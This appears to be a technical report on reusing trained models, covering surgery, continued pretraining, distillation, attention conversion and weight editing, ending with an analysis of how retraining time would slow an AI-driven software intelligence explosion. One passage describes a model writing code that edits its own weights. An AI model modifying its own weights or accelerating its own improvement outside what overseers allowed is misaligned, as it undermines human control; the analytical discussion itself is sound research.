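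How much surgery helped depends on what the team would have done without it. Twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10. If each had used as much compute as Rerun, the restarts would also have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days in total, about four times as much as OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues call their 40-month figure naive, since they would probably have made fewer changes if each one had taken two months. But surgery also meant that the team always had a strong agent, which they needed to test features that only matter at a high level of play.

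The better choice therefore depended on whether the design was still changing. Surgery let the team develop the design quickly. Once they had settled on one, a single restart took another two months, added about 20% to the compute, and produced a better agent. Berner and colleagues see little reason to use surgery when a developer knows the final design and environment from the start.

Both compute figures cover only the GPUs that calculated weight updates, which accounted for about 30% of the money spent. Most of the rest went toward playing the games.

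Introducing items gradually during training had one unexpected advantage. Dota 2 has a powerful item, the Divine Rapier, that drops when its owner dies and can be picked up by an enemy. OpenAI Five first encountered it several months into training and coped with it. When the researchers trained a new agent with every item available from the start, the Rapier could make its play get steadily worse, and the agent kept improving only when they banned the item. They suspect that OpenAI Five avoided this problem because, by the time it encountered the Rapier, each hero's reward depended fully on the whole team's results.

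### Adding new text to an old model

OpenAI Five generated its own training data by playing. A language model's developer, when new text becomes available, can take the safe option of combining it with the old text and training from scratch, or can continue pretraining the existing model, mainly on the new text.

Most models finish pretraining with a very low learning rate, so they adapt slowly if training simply resumes. If the developer raises the rate, the model learns the new text faster but forgets more of the old. To address both problems, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, raised the learning rate back to its earlier peak over the first 1% of the new training, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. They also mixed some of the old text into every batch, a method called replay.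 Replayed tokens replaced new ones, so replay didn't add to the compute.

The updated models trained first on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a mostly English collection, and then on either 300 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a newer English collection, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. The retrained models started from random weights and trained on the Pile and the second dataset together.

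| Model and new text | Training | Loss on old text | Loss on new text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million, English | Continued, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| 405 million, English | Continued, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| 405 million, English | Retrained on everything | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 405 million, German | Continued, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| 405 million, German | Continued, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
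| 405 million, German | Retrained on everything | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 10 billion, English | Continued, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 10 billion, English | Continued, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 10 billion, English | Retrained on everything | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

With replay, the average loss came within 0.02 of full retraining in every case, but the continued models were slightly better on the new text and still somewhat worse on the old. At 10 billion parameters, the loss on old text was 0.07 higher than after retraining, which might matter to a developer who cares about rare facts in the old data. Average scores on standard English tests were about the same.

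The amount of replay is a trade-off too. In the English test at 405 million parameters, 50% replay exactly matched the average loss of full retraining, but the model did worse on the new text than with 5% replay. Even 1% replay prevented much of the forgetting. Ibrahim and colleagues also got poor results when they fed a model one subject area after another, and they advise updating general models on a mixture of subjects.

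As with growth, the saving depends on whether one counts the first model's training. The English update saved half, using 300 billion tokens instead of the 600 billion needed for retraining, and the German update saved 60%. Counting the 300 billion tokens used to train the first model removes the saving, because updating and retraining then use the same number of tokens. Continued pretraining is worthwhile when the developer needs the earlier model anyway.

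That is the normal situation for a company that releases regular updates, and its saving accumulates. Suppose an equal batch of new text arrives before each of $n$ releases. Retraining on everything takes 1 unit of compute for the first release, 2 for the second and so on, whereas continued pretraining takes 1 unit each time. The total saving is

$$1 - \frac{n}{n(n+1)/2} = 1 - \frac{2}{n+1},$$

or two thirds over five releases. This assumes that each update works as well as the single update in the experiments above. After five rounds of raising the learning rate, small losses on old text might add up.

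Ibrahim and colleagues suggest avoiding the repeated rises by keeping the learning rate high and constant from one dataset to the next. For each release, the developer copies the model and lowers the rate only for the copy, while the main run continues from the original. DeepSeek did something similar in 2024, when it took a copy of DeepSeek-V2 saved before the learning rate fell and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens, 30% of them from the old data. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its general language ability.

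Liew and Kato found that the slowdown was weak in models that kept their size, so an extensively trained model may still be a good starting point if the developer doesn't need a bigger one.

Companies outside the large AI laboratories now use this method on other developers' models. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters continued pretraining an open Qwen model on 200 billion tokens, including legal and news text. The company had first tried cheaper fine-tuning, which improved performance on the intended tasks but damaged other abilities. Computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000. The whole two-year effort cost about $40 million, mostly for expenses such as people and infrastructure, so saving on pretraining reduces only part of the cost of such a project.

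Another of Lorica's examples, the software company C3 AI, has repeated its training process across five generations as stronger open models appeared. It reuses its data and tests each time, but not the weights it trained before. Even a developer that never starts from random weights may do better by switching to someone else's newer model than by continuing with its own.

### How long do developers keep one pretrained model?

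DeepSeek's V3 line is the best-documented example at large scale, because the company publishes the models' weights and reports on how it trained them. DeepSeek built a year of major releases on V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active.

| Release | Starting point | Main additional training |
|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | Random weights | 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining |
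| R1, January 2025 | V3's base model | Reinforcement learning and example answers |
| V3.1, August 2025 | V3's base model | About 840 billion more tokens, then new post-training |
| V3.2, December 2025 | V3.1 | About 950 billion more tokens, then more reinforcement learning |

A base model has finished pretraining but not post-training. By DeepSeek's account, reinforcement learning alone raised a preliminary version of R1 from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, without a new base model. Developers can also change some of an existing model's design. Training on extra tokens helped V3.2 adapt to a form of attention that takes less computation because each token draws on only a selection of the earlier ones.

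The two later rounds of pretraining together added about 12% to V3's original token count. Post-training grew faster. It took about 0.2% of the GPU-hours reported for the original V3, while DeepSeek put V3.2's post-training at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Reusing the base model spared DeepSeek most of the expense of each release, but post-training, which was still necessary, made up a growing share of the work.

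None of these releases changed V3's size. DeepSeek had started V3 itself from random weights when it wanted a model almost three times as large as its 236-billion-parameter V2. The company didn't report training V3.2's design from scratch, so nobody outside it can say whether a restart would have produced a better model, as it did for OpenAI Five.

Continued pretraining can also be almost as large as the original run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training its earlier K2 base model on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, about as many as it used to train K2 in the first place. Lorica reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, then built its own coding model from K2.5. The weights have therefore been through at least three major rounds of training at two companies.

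OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less. The following distinctions matter when reading claims about their models:

- **Official statements.** Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, states that the model is not a modification or fine-tuned version of an earlier one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship model, credits advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. That suggests a new base model but doesn't establish one, because better pretraining could also mean continuing with an old one.
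- **Press reports.** In September 2026, OpenAI reportedly shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, but will use its base model for further reinforcement learning.
- **Outside inference.** In late 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that OpenAI had not completed and widely deployed a new full-scale pretraining run for a frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. If so, much of the company's progress in between came from post-training. OpenAI has not published enough to check this.

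Anthropic's version numbers also don't show whether a new model was trained from scratch or from an earlier model. Two releases with consecutive numbers may share a base model or have separate ones. A later training data cutoff doesn't show this either, because both a restart and continued pretraining could produce it.

The GPT-6.1 report, if accurate, shows why a base model is valuable even when a release fails. A developer can discard post-training that produced unwanted behaviour and try again from the same base model, without repeating the longer run that created it. This is still a partial restart, because the developer has to redo the reinforcement learning. As post-training takes up more of the total compute, going back to the base model saves a smaller share of that total.

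### Changing the weights without training

OpenAI's Dota team once improved their agent by accident. Early in the project, they gave the network 128 numbers to indicate how far each hero should value the team's reward over its own. They soon dropped the experiment, but their surgery tools couldn't easily remove the numbers. While investigating a failed surgery, a team member found that setting all 128 to zero produced an agent that won about 55% of its games against the unedited one. Moving the numbers in random directions always made the agent worse. Berner and colleagues couldn't explain why zero was special. They think training didn't find the improvement because it barely changed the reward being optimised, which included points for intermediate achievements.

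In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT reported that a language model could find edits of this kind deliberately. They let GPT-6 Astra use Python code to read and change the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space for an answer. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, 85 of the first 96 test answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra could not use gradients and was allowed 50 passes through the small model on practice problems.

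*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which replicates the work with Anthropic's Claude, explains what Astra changed. It traced the repetition to one direction in the running vector, which the feed-forward blocks of layers 15 and 19 were adding to. It then subtracted that direction from 64 columns of the output matrix in each block. With 1,024 numbers in a column, this changed

$$2 \times 64 \times 1{,}024 = 131{,}072$$

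weights, or 0.016% of the model. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%, and the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the score rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

These numbers make the result look more impressive as a replacement for training than it is. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reduced the same repetition with ordinary gradient descent. Training on 7,111 of the small model's own answers took nine minutes on one GPU and changed 4,096 weights, a thirty-second as many as Astra changed. The paper's smallest version changed only 140. Astra's edit worked differently, because the size of its adjustment depends on the input, but a conventional method could clearly find a comparable repair with little compute.

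It is also unclear how well the editing model understands what it changes. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model allowed a set number of trials may find a helpful edit by searching, without understanding the weights. *WeightBench* (2026), a test that limits both the number of trials and the size of edits, found that models could write small control networks from scratch but weren't yet precise enough to patch large language models without serious damage elsewhere.

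In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters became more accurate by writing code that edited its own weights. It checked each edit by having the old and new versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. When told only that some of its weights were corrupted, it also worked out which matrix was damaged and how to repair it.

Such edits probably work best when something specific is holding a model back. The MIT researchers also gave Astra a small Google model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself. Astra's best edit raised the model's MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%, according to IT之家. The researchers concluded that editing can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has, but won't necessarily give it a new ability.

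## What can be kept when the new design does not fit the old weights?

Growth works when the source and target share a basic design, so that every old matrix has a place in the new network. Many advances do not meet that condition. A developer may want a form of attention that needs less compute, a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) or an agent that learns by another algorithm. The developer can still use the old model by training a new network of any design to imitate its outputs, or by replacing only the part that changes and keeping the other weights.

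### Learning from the old model's outputs

In distillation, a trained model (the teacher) supplies training targets for another model (the student). Ordinary pretraining shows the student only which token came next. The teacher gives a probability for every token that could have come next, so the student gets more information from the same text. The usual loss for each token mixes both signals:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log p(x) + \alpha\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

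Here $x$ is the actual next token, $p$ is the student's probabilities and $q$ is the teacher's. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\alpha$ sets how much the teacher's probabilities count.

Suppose a sentence reads "she poured the tea into a cup". The teacher gives "mug" a 30% probability as the last word, and the student gives it 10%. The first term lowers the student's probability for "mug" because the actual word was "cup", while the second raises it toward the teacher's 30% because "mug" would also have been a sensible guess.

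Matching probabilities is straightforward only when both models use the same tokenizer, as *Beyond Student* (2026) points out. When the tokenizers differ, the student can train on text the teacher generated. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a model with 300 million parameters generated text for a student of the same size. The student reached a loss of 3.44 when half of its training text was real and 4.07 when all of it came from the teacher, compared with the teacher's own loss of 3.71. Real text was very scarce in this test (about 209 million tokens, repeated 16 times), so the benefit may be smaller for a developer with plenty of text.

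Distillation places almost no limits on the student's design, but all of the student's weights start out random. The student can pick up the teacher's biases or hidden traits along with its knowledge.

### Can a weaker model teach a stronger one?

Developers mostly use distillation to compress a large model into a small one. To shorten the training of a new flagship, they would usually have to distill a weaker model into a larger one, because the best available teacher is usually the previous model.

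Qin, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Knowledge Inheritance for Pre-trained Language Models* with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. The teacher had 125 million parameters and the student 355 million. They lowered $\alpha$ steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 40,000 of the student's 125,000 steps. By then the student was almost as good as a model trained from scratch for 55,000 steps, a saving of 27% in steps. Running the teacher adds about 12% to the compute for each of those steps, which reduces the saving to 19%. A developer can avoid repeating that computation by storing the teacher's probabilities, and storing them for only the ten most likely tokens out of about 50,000 was enough.

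Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher. The teacher also trained for 125,000 steps, each using about a third as much compute as a step of the larger model. Its training therefore took as much compute as about 44,000 steps of the larger model, nearly three times the 15,000 steps the teacher had saved by that point.

The benefit also shrank during training, as it did in many growth experiments. On GLUE, the student led the from-scratch model by 7.0 points after 5,000 steps, 2.4 after 45,000 and 0.6 at the end. The teacher's influence also had to stop. When Qin and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at one half throughout, the student started well but finished worse than it did with a declining $\alpha$, because it was still imitating a model it had overtaken.

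In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers. The table shows the change relative to ordinary training, where positive numbers are improvements. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. The last column is the extra compute needed to run the teacher during the student's training, estimated from parameter counts.

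| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's tokens | Perplexity, similar text | Perplexity, other text | Accuracy on 15 tests | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 30 billion | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% | 14% |
| 0.7 billion | 100 billion | +0.4% | +3.1% | +0.7% | 14% |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% | 33% |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% | 33% |
| 8 billion | 300 billion | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% | 157% |

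A weaker teacher can help, but not by much. The student's accuracy was about 40% without a teacher, so a 1.3% relative improvement is only half a percentage point. Lu and Liu also tried six values of $\alpha$ for each teacher and reported the best one for each kind of test, which makes small gains look slightly larger than they are.

The extra compute could instead go to longer training. In the same study, ordinary training on 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion lowered perplexity on similar text by about 6%. A developer who used a third more compute to train on extra text would therefore probably lower that perplexity by more than the 1.0% gained from an equally trained teacher of the same size. A teacher is more attractive if it has trained for much longer, if its probabilities are already stored, or if there is no more good text to train on.

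### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, looked for general rules, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. With the simple estimates used so far, the full cost of distillation is

$$C \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T,$$

where $N$ is a model's parameter count, $D$ is its training tokens, and the subscripts stand for student and teacher. The first term pays for training the student, the second for running the teacher on the student's text, and the third for training the teacher.

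If a teacher model already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does at least as well. If the developer also has to train the teacher and will use it for only one student, ordinary training is the better choice. A teacher can still be worth training if it serves several students or if the developer also sells access to it.

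The teacher's size and training length affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Lowering that loss improved the student up to a point, then made it worse, apparently because the student couldn't imitate so strong a model. Lu and Liu saw a similar reversal in test accuracy, which improved less with the 8-billion-parameter teacher than with a smaller one trained on the same number of tokens.

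Busbridge and colleagues found less benefit from weak teachers. For a student with 1.8 billion parameters trained at the compute-optimal ratio, only teachers trained with about $10^{21}$ FLOP, roughly 2.5 times the student's own training compute, brought an improvement. But their students learned only from the teacher ($\alpha = 1$), whereas students with successful weak teachers in the other two studies also learned from real text. A student larger than its teacher could reach a lower loss than the teacher for a while, but with enough tokens its loss rose back to the teacher's level. Busbridge and colleagues suggest starting with distillation and switching to ordinary training later, much as Qin's team did in 2021.

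An existing model can therefore shorten the training of its successor, but the successor still needs most of a full run.

### Replacing one part of a trained model

Conversion keeps far more of the earlier training. The developer removes one component, puts a new one in its place and trains the model briefly until the parts work together. Most published cases replace attention, because standard attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones and so gets slower as the text gets longer. Linear attention instead keeps a summary of fixed size, $S$, and updates it with every token:

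$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t S_t.$$

$F_t$ controls how much of the old summary remains, $y_t$ is the output, and $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's query, key and value vectors. Standard attention uses the same three vectors, so the new layer can reuse the matrices that produce them. Only the parts that control the summary need new weights.

Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, converted Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in this way:

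1. Copy the old attention matrices into the new layers.
2. Train each new layer to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaces, on 100 million tokens.
3. Distil the whole model from the original, on 250 to 700 million tokens.
4. Train it on longer texts, for another 100 million tokens.

A typical conversion used 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of the number used in the original pretraining. Converting the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, took under three days on eight GPUs and cost less than $2,000.

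| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | HellaSwag before | HellaSwag after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71.7 | 68.2 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| 32 billion | 81.8 | 76.6 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| 72 billion | 83.4 | 77.5 | 87.4 | 85.7 |

Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, barely fell, but MMLU scores fell substantially. The 7-billion-parameter model did better than the others because it used a newer form of linear attention. With the older form, its MMLU score fell to 65.7, a drop similar to those of the larger models. The converted models were also weak on harder tasks with long texts, and a converted reasoning model gained less than the original from writing longer answers.

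Without the layer-by-layer matching in step 2, the model never reached the same quality, even with longer training. Starting the attention matrices from random weights also made the result worse, but less than one might expect. Goldstein and colleagues take this as a sign that factual knowledge is mostly in the feed-forward layers. Freezing those layers during distillation made the result worse too, so the old weights were a good starting point but still had to adapt to the new component.

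A converted model can lose less if it keeps some of the original attention layers. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) kept a quarter of them in Qwen3 models. They tested replacing each layer on its own, then kept those whose replacement most hurt the model's ability to find facts in a text, relative to the harm to its common-sense reasoning. The conversion used 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the number used in pretraining, whereas earlier methods of this kind had used between 7 billion and 400 billion. They report that the converted models perform about as well as the originals, and better on long texts.

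Other work from 2026 suggests that such conversions are becoming less damaging and require less training than before. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) sets the new parts' starting values from measurements of the old attention, which cut the training tokens needed by a factor of 4.9 to 9.2 compared with simple copying. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) found that two models, with about 4 and 7 billion parameters, could still do long-text retrieval and reasoning after 75% of their attention layers were replaced.

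These savings apply to making an existing model cheaper to run, which is easier than making a better one. Distillation trains the student to imitate the old model. Goldstein's team suspects that features the old model lacks bring little benefit in so short a conversion, because the student has no time to learn to use them. Chen's team says converted hybrids typically do worse than hybrids trained from scratch. If a new form of attention would let a model learn more from its text, a developer would have to pretrain with it to get that benefit.

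DeepSeek has used both approaches. It converted V3.2 to sparse attention through continued pretraining, first training only the new component that selects earlier tokens, on 2.1 billion tokens with all other weights frozen (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). For the next generation it did a much longer pretraining run, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports as 32 trillion tokens for the smaller V4-Flash, more than twice V3's original total. DeepSeek made the conversion one stage of this new run, using ordinary attention for the first trillion tokens and introducing sparse attention later.

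### New tokenizers and optimisers

A new tokenizer makes the old token table useless, since its rows belong to tokens that may no longer exist, but the layers between input and output can be kept. *Bolmo* (2025) describes models that were converted from existing token-based models to read individual bytes, the units in which computers store text. They match or beat leading token-based models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. Small added networks group the bytes into patches, so the old layers still receive larger pieces of text. According to *One Byte, One Token* (2026), converting the 7-billion-parameter model took about 49 billion tokens. That is over 20 times as many as Chen's attention conversion took. Switching between two ordinary tokenizers is a smaller change, and several methods calculate starting values for the new table so that the model recovers quickly.

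A new optimiser leaves every weight usable. The open question is whether weights trained with one optimiser respond worse to another, and three papers from 2026 on fine-tuning disagree:

- In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), switching from Adam to Muon for full fine-tuning left perplexity about 1% higher than staying with Adam.
- *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) also found that models pretrained with AdamW did better if they kept it, but models pretrained with Muon showed no consistent preference. These models had only 60 million parameters.
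- *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found little evidence of a penalty. Its tests included public models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Even the least favourable result is a small drawback compared with pretraining again. None of the three studies tests a switch during long continued pretraining, where a small disadvantage could have more time to grow or disappear.

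### Passing experience to a different agent

OpenAI Five's surgery worked because each new network was a modified version of the old one. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) proposes reusing earlier training even when the new agent has a different network and learning algorithm. It proposes making this a normal way of doing research, so that a team can try a better idea without repeating weeks of training.

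The QDagger method needs the old agent's choices and some of its recorded experience, but not its weights. The new agent first trains on the recordings, learning to predict rewards and to imitate the old agent. It then acts for itself while still learning to imitate what the old agent would have done in the same situations. The emphasis on imitation falls to zero, after which the new agent learns only from rewards.

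In the main test of a changed design, the old agent played Atari video games with a network of three convolutional layers, which process images. The new agent had 15 such layers and a more advanced algorithm. After 50 million frames of play, it was nearly as good as the same design trained from scratch for 100 million. That saved about 48 hours on one GPU. The comparison doesn't count the old agent's training, which took more than 200 million frames on its smaller network.

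The head start did not always last. On a task where a simulated human body learns to run, the new agent led for the first 10 million steps before the from-scratch agent caught up. Continued imitation was a handicap here too. A version of the Atari agent that never stopped imitating its teacher outperformed it but soon levelled off.

A third test, steering simulated high-altitude balloons, compared this approach with keeping the old weights. The old agent had trained for 40 days. With its help, a new agent with a different network overtook it after 10 to 12 hours of training, but training the old agent's own weights further gave a better result than both. Agarwal and colleagues think the old agent had an advantage because it had trained on a wider region and the new agents had no access to the recordings from that training. If so, the old agent's weights held some learning that the new agents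 could not observe.

### What survives each kind of change

How much a developer can keep depends mainly on how many of the old matrices still have a role in the new design. The last column gives amounts from published cases, which differ in model size and in how good the result had to be.

| Change | What the developer can keep | What has to be learned again | Further training in published cases |
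|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | All weights, and the optimiser's averages for the old layers | The new layers' roles, and how old and new layers work together | 300 billion tokens to grow from 17 to 35 billion parameters |
| New attention | Feed-forward layers and token tables; often the query, key and value matrices | The new mechanism, with small adjustments elsewhere | 0.35 to 2.3 billion tokens for cheaper attention; about 950 billion for DeepSeek-V3.2 |
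| New tokenizer | Most of the layers between the input and output tables | The tables and any added parts that read or write text | About 49 billion tokens to move a 7-billion-parameter model to bytes |
| New data | All weights | The new material, with some old text mixed in to prevent forgetting | 200 to 300 billion tokens in controlled tests |
| New optimiser | All weights | The optimiser's running averages | No separate stage needed; penalties in fine-tuning were small or absent |
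| Unrelated design | Only the old model's outputs and recorded data | All weights | Most of a full run |

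## How much would retraining slow an AI that improves itself?

Some researchers expect AI systems to take over AI research. Better AI would then find better algorithms, which would make better AI. If each round took less time than the last, AI would improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips, a process called a software intelligence explosion. One objection is that training a frontier model takes months, and many new algorithms can't help with the next round of research until someone has trained a model that uses them.

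In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI progress speeds up from twice its normal pace to as much as 100 times. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* points out that this multiple has to include the time spent training the AIs. At 100 times the normal pace, a year's worth of normal progress takes less than four days, and 27 years' worth would fit into a single 100-day training run.

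Tom Davidson replied to the objection in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent it. However, his two ways of estimating the delay give very different answers.

### What if training always takes three months?

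Davidson estimates that frontier models come one to two years apart and that the training run takes about three months. Suppose a developer spends 12 months on research and then three on training, and AI makes the research faster and faster.

| Speed of research | Research time | Full cycle if training stays at 3 months | Full cycle if training speeds up equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 months | 15 months | 15 months |
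| 2 times | 6 months | 9 months | 7.5 months |
| 4 times | 3 months | 6 months | 3.75 months |
| 16 times | 0.75 months | 3.75 months | 0.94 months |

If training time stays fixed at three months, research that is 16 times faster gives the developer only four times as many generations of AI in the same period. Each generation still takes at least three months, however fast the research becomes.

Retraining time limits how often a new generation appears, but not how much better each one is. More capable AI researchers could discover more in the same three months, so progress might still accelerate because each generation improves more than the last. Retraining time is therefore a much stronger objection to an intelligence explosion lasting weeks than to one lasting several years.

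### From five doublings to six

Davidson's theoretical argument covers the case where training speeds up too. It uses a standard economic model of technology, in which more research brings more improvements but the improvements get harder to find. Software doubles when better algorithms give the same benefit as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Let $N$ be the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. Davidson estimates that $N$ is roughly 5, but it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

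To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the developer also has to halve the training time. Developers would normally use an algorithm that makes training twice as efficient to train a more capable model, but they could instead train an equally capable model with half the compute, in half the time. Five doublings of software then double the pace of research, and a sixth halves the training time, so $N$ becomes 6.

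The effect on the length of the explosion follows from the definition of $N$. If $S$ is the level of software relative to the start, the pace of progress grows in proportion to $S^{1/N}$. Adding up the time taken by all future doublings gives

$$T = \frac{N d}{\ln 2},$$

where $d$ is how long software would take to double at the starting pace. The total is finite because each doubling takes less time than the one before. (In the model, software becomes infinitely good at time $T$. In reality, progress would run into some other limit first.)

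Since $T$ is proportional to $N$, raising $N$ from 5 to 6 makes the explosion take 20% longer. In an extreme case where the pace doubles every time software does, $N$ goes from 1 to 2 and the explosion takes twice as long. Retraining therefore slows the fastest explosions by the largest proportion.

The argument assumes that research and training happen one after the other. Developers keep improving their algorithms while the next model trains, which should make the delay smaller. The argument also assumes that training parallelises well enough that halving the compute halves the time. Davidson notes that if it doesn't, retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more.

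### Simulating the explosion

Davidson also built two spreadsheets, which both start with an AI that can do all AI research and that took 100 days and $10^{29}$ FLOP to train. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 200 times less compute. Only the training time affects the result, not the amount of compute, because the spreadsheets measure progress relative to the starting model.

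One sheet leaves out retraining and applies every software improvement immediately. This suits changes such as better prompting or tools, more efficient ways of running a finished model, and perhaps fine-tuning. The other sheet splits compute equally between research and continuous training.

For $N = 3$, two equations reproduce the sheet with training closely. $R$ is the total research done so far and $E$ is the effective compute that has gone into training the AI, meaning FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Both start at 1, and $t$ is in days:

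$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{E}{60}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{R^{1.5}}{100}.$$

At its initial productivity, the AI would take 60 days to double the total amount of research, and its productivity rises in proportion to $E$. The second equation uses half the compute of the original 100-day run, but each FLOP becomes more effective as algorithms improve. The exponent of 1.5 corresponds to $N = 3$, because software then grows at a rate proportional to $R^{1.5}/R$, which is the cube root of $R^{1.5}$.

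Progress is slow at first because a day of training adds only half a percent to a total that took 100 days to build. In Davidson's table, effective training compute reaches 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. He gives the 200-day figure as 100 times in the text, but the equations agree with the table.

The next table gives the number of months until software becomes infinitely good in the model. Davidson didn't report a 30-day result for $N = 2$.

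| $N$ | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day initial run | With retraining, 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Without retraining, the results are close to those from the formula for $T$, which gives 152 days, or five months, for $N = 3$ and a starting doubling time of 35 days. Including training makes the explosion take about three times as long if the initial run took 100 days, and about twice as long if it took 30. The slowdown is smaller with the shorter run because each new day of training then adds 1.7% to the starting total instead of 0.5%.

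Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months if the first AI to automate research takes three months to train. It could still finish that quickly if developers shortened their training runs beforehand, or if they got large gains from post-training and from running models more efficiently. DeepSeek's R1 shows how large the gains from post-training can be.

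### What the spreadsheet counts as retraining

In the sheet with retraining, new training adds to the old total and no model is discarded, so on day 200 the AI still benefits from all the compute used before day 0. This is closer to one long run with improving algorithms than to a series of from-scratch runs, and the 16-month figure already depends on the assumption that earlier training carries over.

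The note also mentions a version by the AI researcher Ege Erdil in which new models have to start from scratch, but it gives no results for it. A rough calculation with the same assumptions suggests that the difference could be large. Suppose the developer spends 100 days on research, then starts a new model with half the compute and trains it for 100 days. Without a better AI to help, research has made each FLOP 4.4 times as effective by day 100. With half the compute of the original run, the new model reaches 2.2 times the original's effective compute on day 200, compared with 13 times in the spreadsheet. A developer that had to start from scratch might therefore wait much longer than 16 months.

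The comparison may also understate the delay. Davidson describes the sheet without retraining as putting all its compute into research, twice as much as the other sheet, but he gives both the same starting pace. If twice the compute made research twice as fast, as he assumes elsewhere in the note, the explosion without retraining would take about two and a half months instead of five, and the 16 months with retraining would be more than six times as long.

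### Why is one estimate so much higher?

For $N = 3$, the theoretical argument gives four doublings instead of three, which makes the explosion a third longer, at just under seven months instead of five. The spreadsheet gives 10 or 16 months. Most of the gap comes from differences in when the training runs get shorter.

In the theoretical argument, developers shorten their training runs as research speeds up. A 100-day run would already have shrunk to about 10 days by the time software progress is 10 times as fast as today. The spreadsheet starts at roughly that pace, but with a full 100-day run. Davidson considers the spreadsheet the better guide if AI takes over research suddenly, before developers have adapted. If the change is gradual, he expects the delay to be closer to the theoretical estimate.

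The 30-day results support this explanation, because the delay shrinks when the initial run is shorter. They leave open whether developers would have shortened their runs in time.

### Frontier runs have been getting longer

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has instead grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 GPUs. Some large models take less time, such as LongCat-Flash, which trained in 30 days.

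Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in *The longest training run* (2022) that training runs longer than 14 to 15 months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and overtake the earlier run. Epoch AI later lowered this limit to about nine months and estimated that frontier runs would reach it around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from 2025 to 2029.

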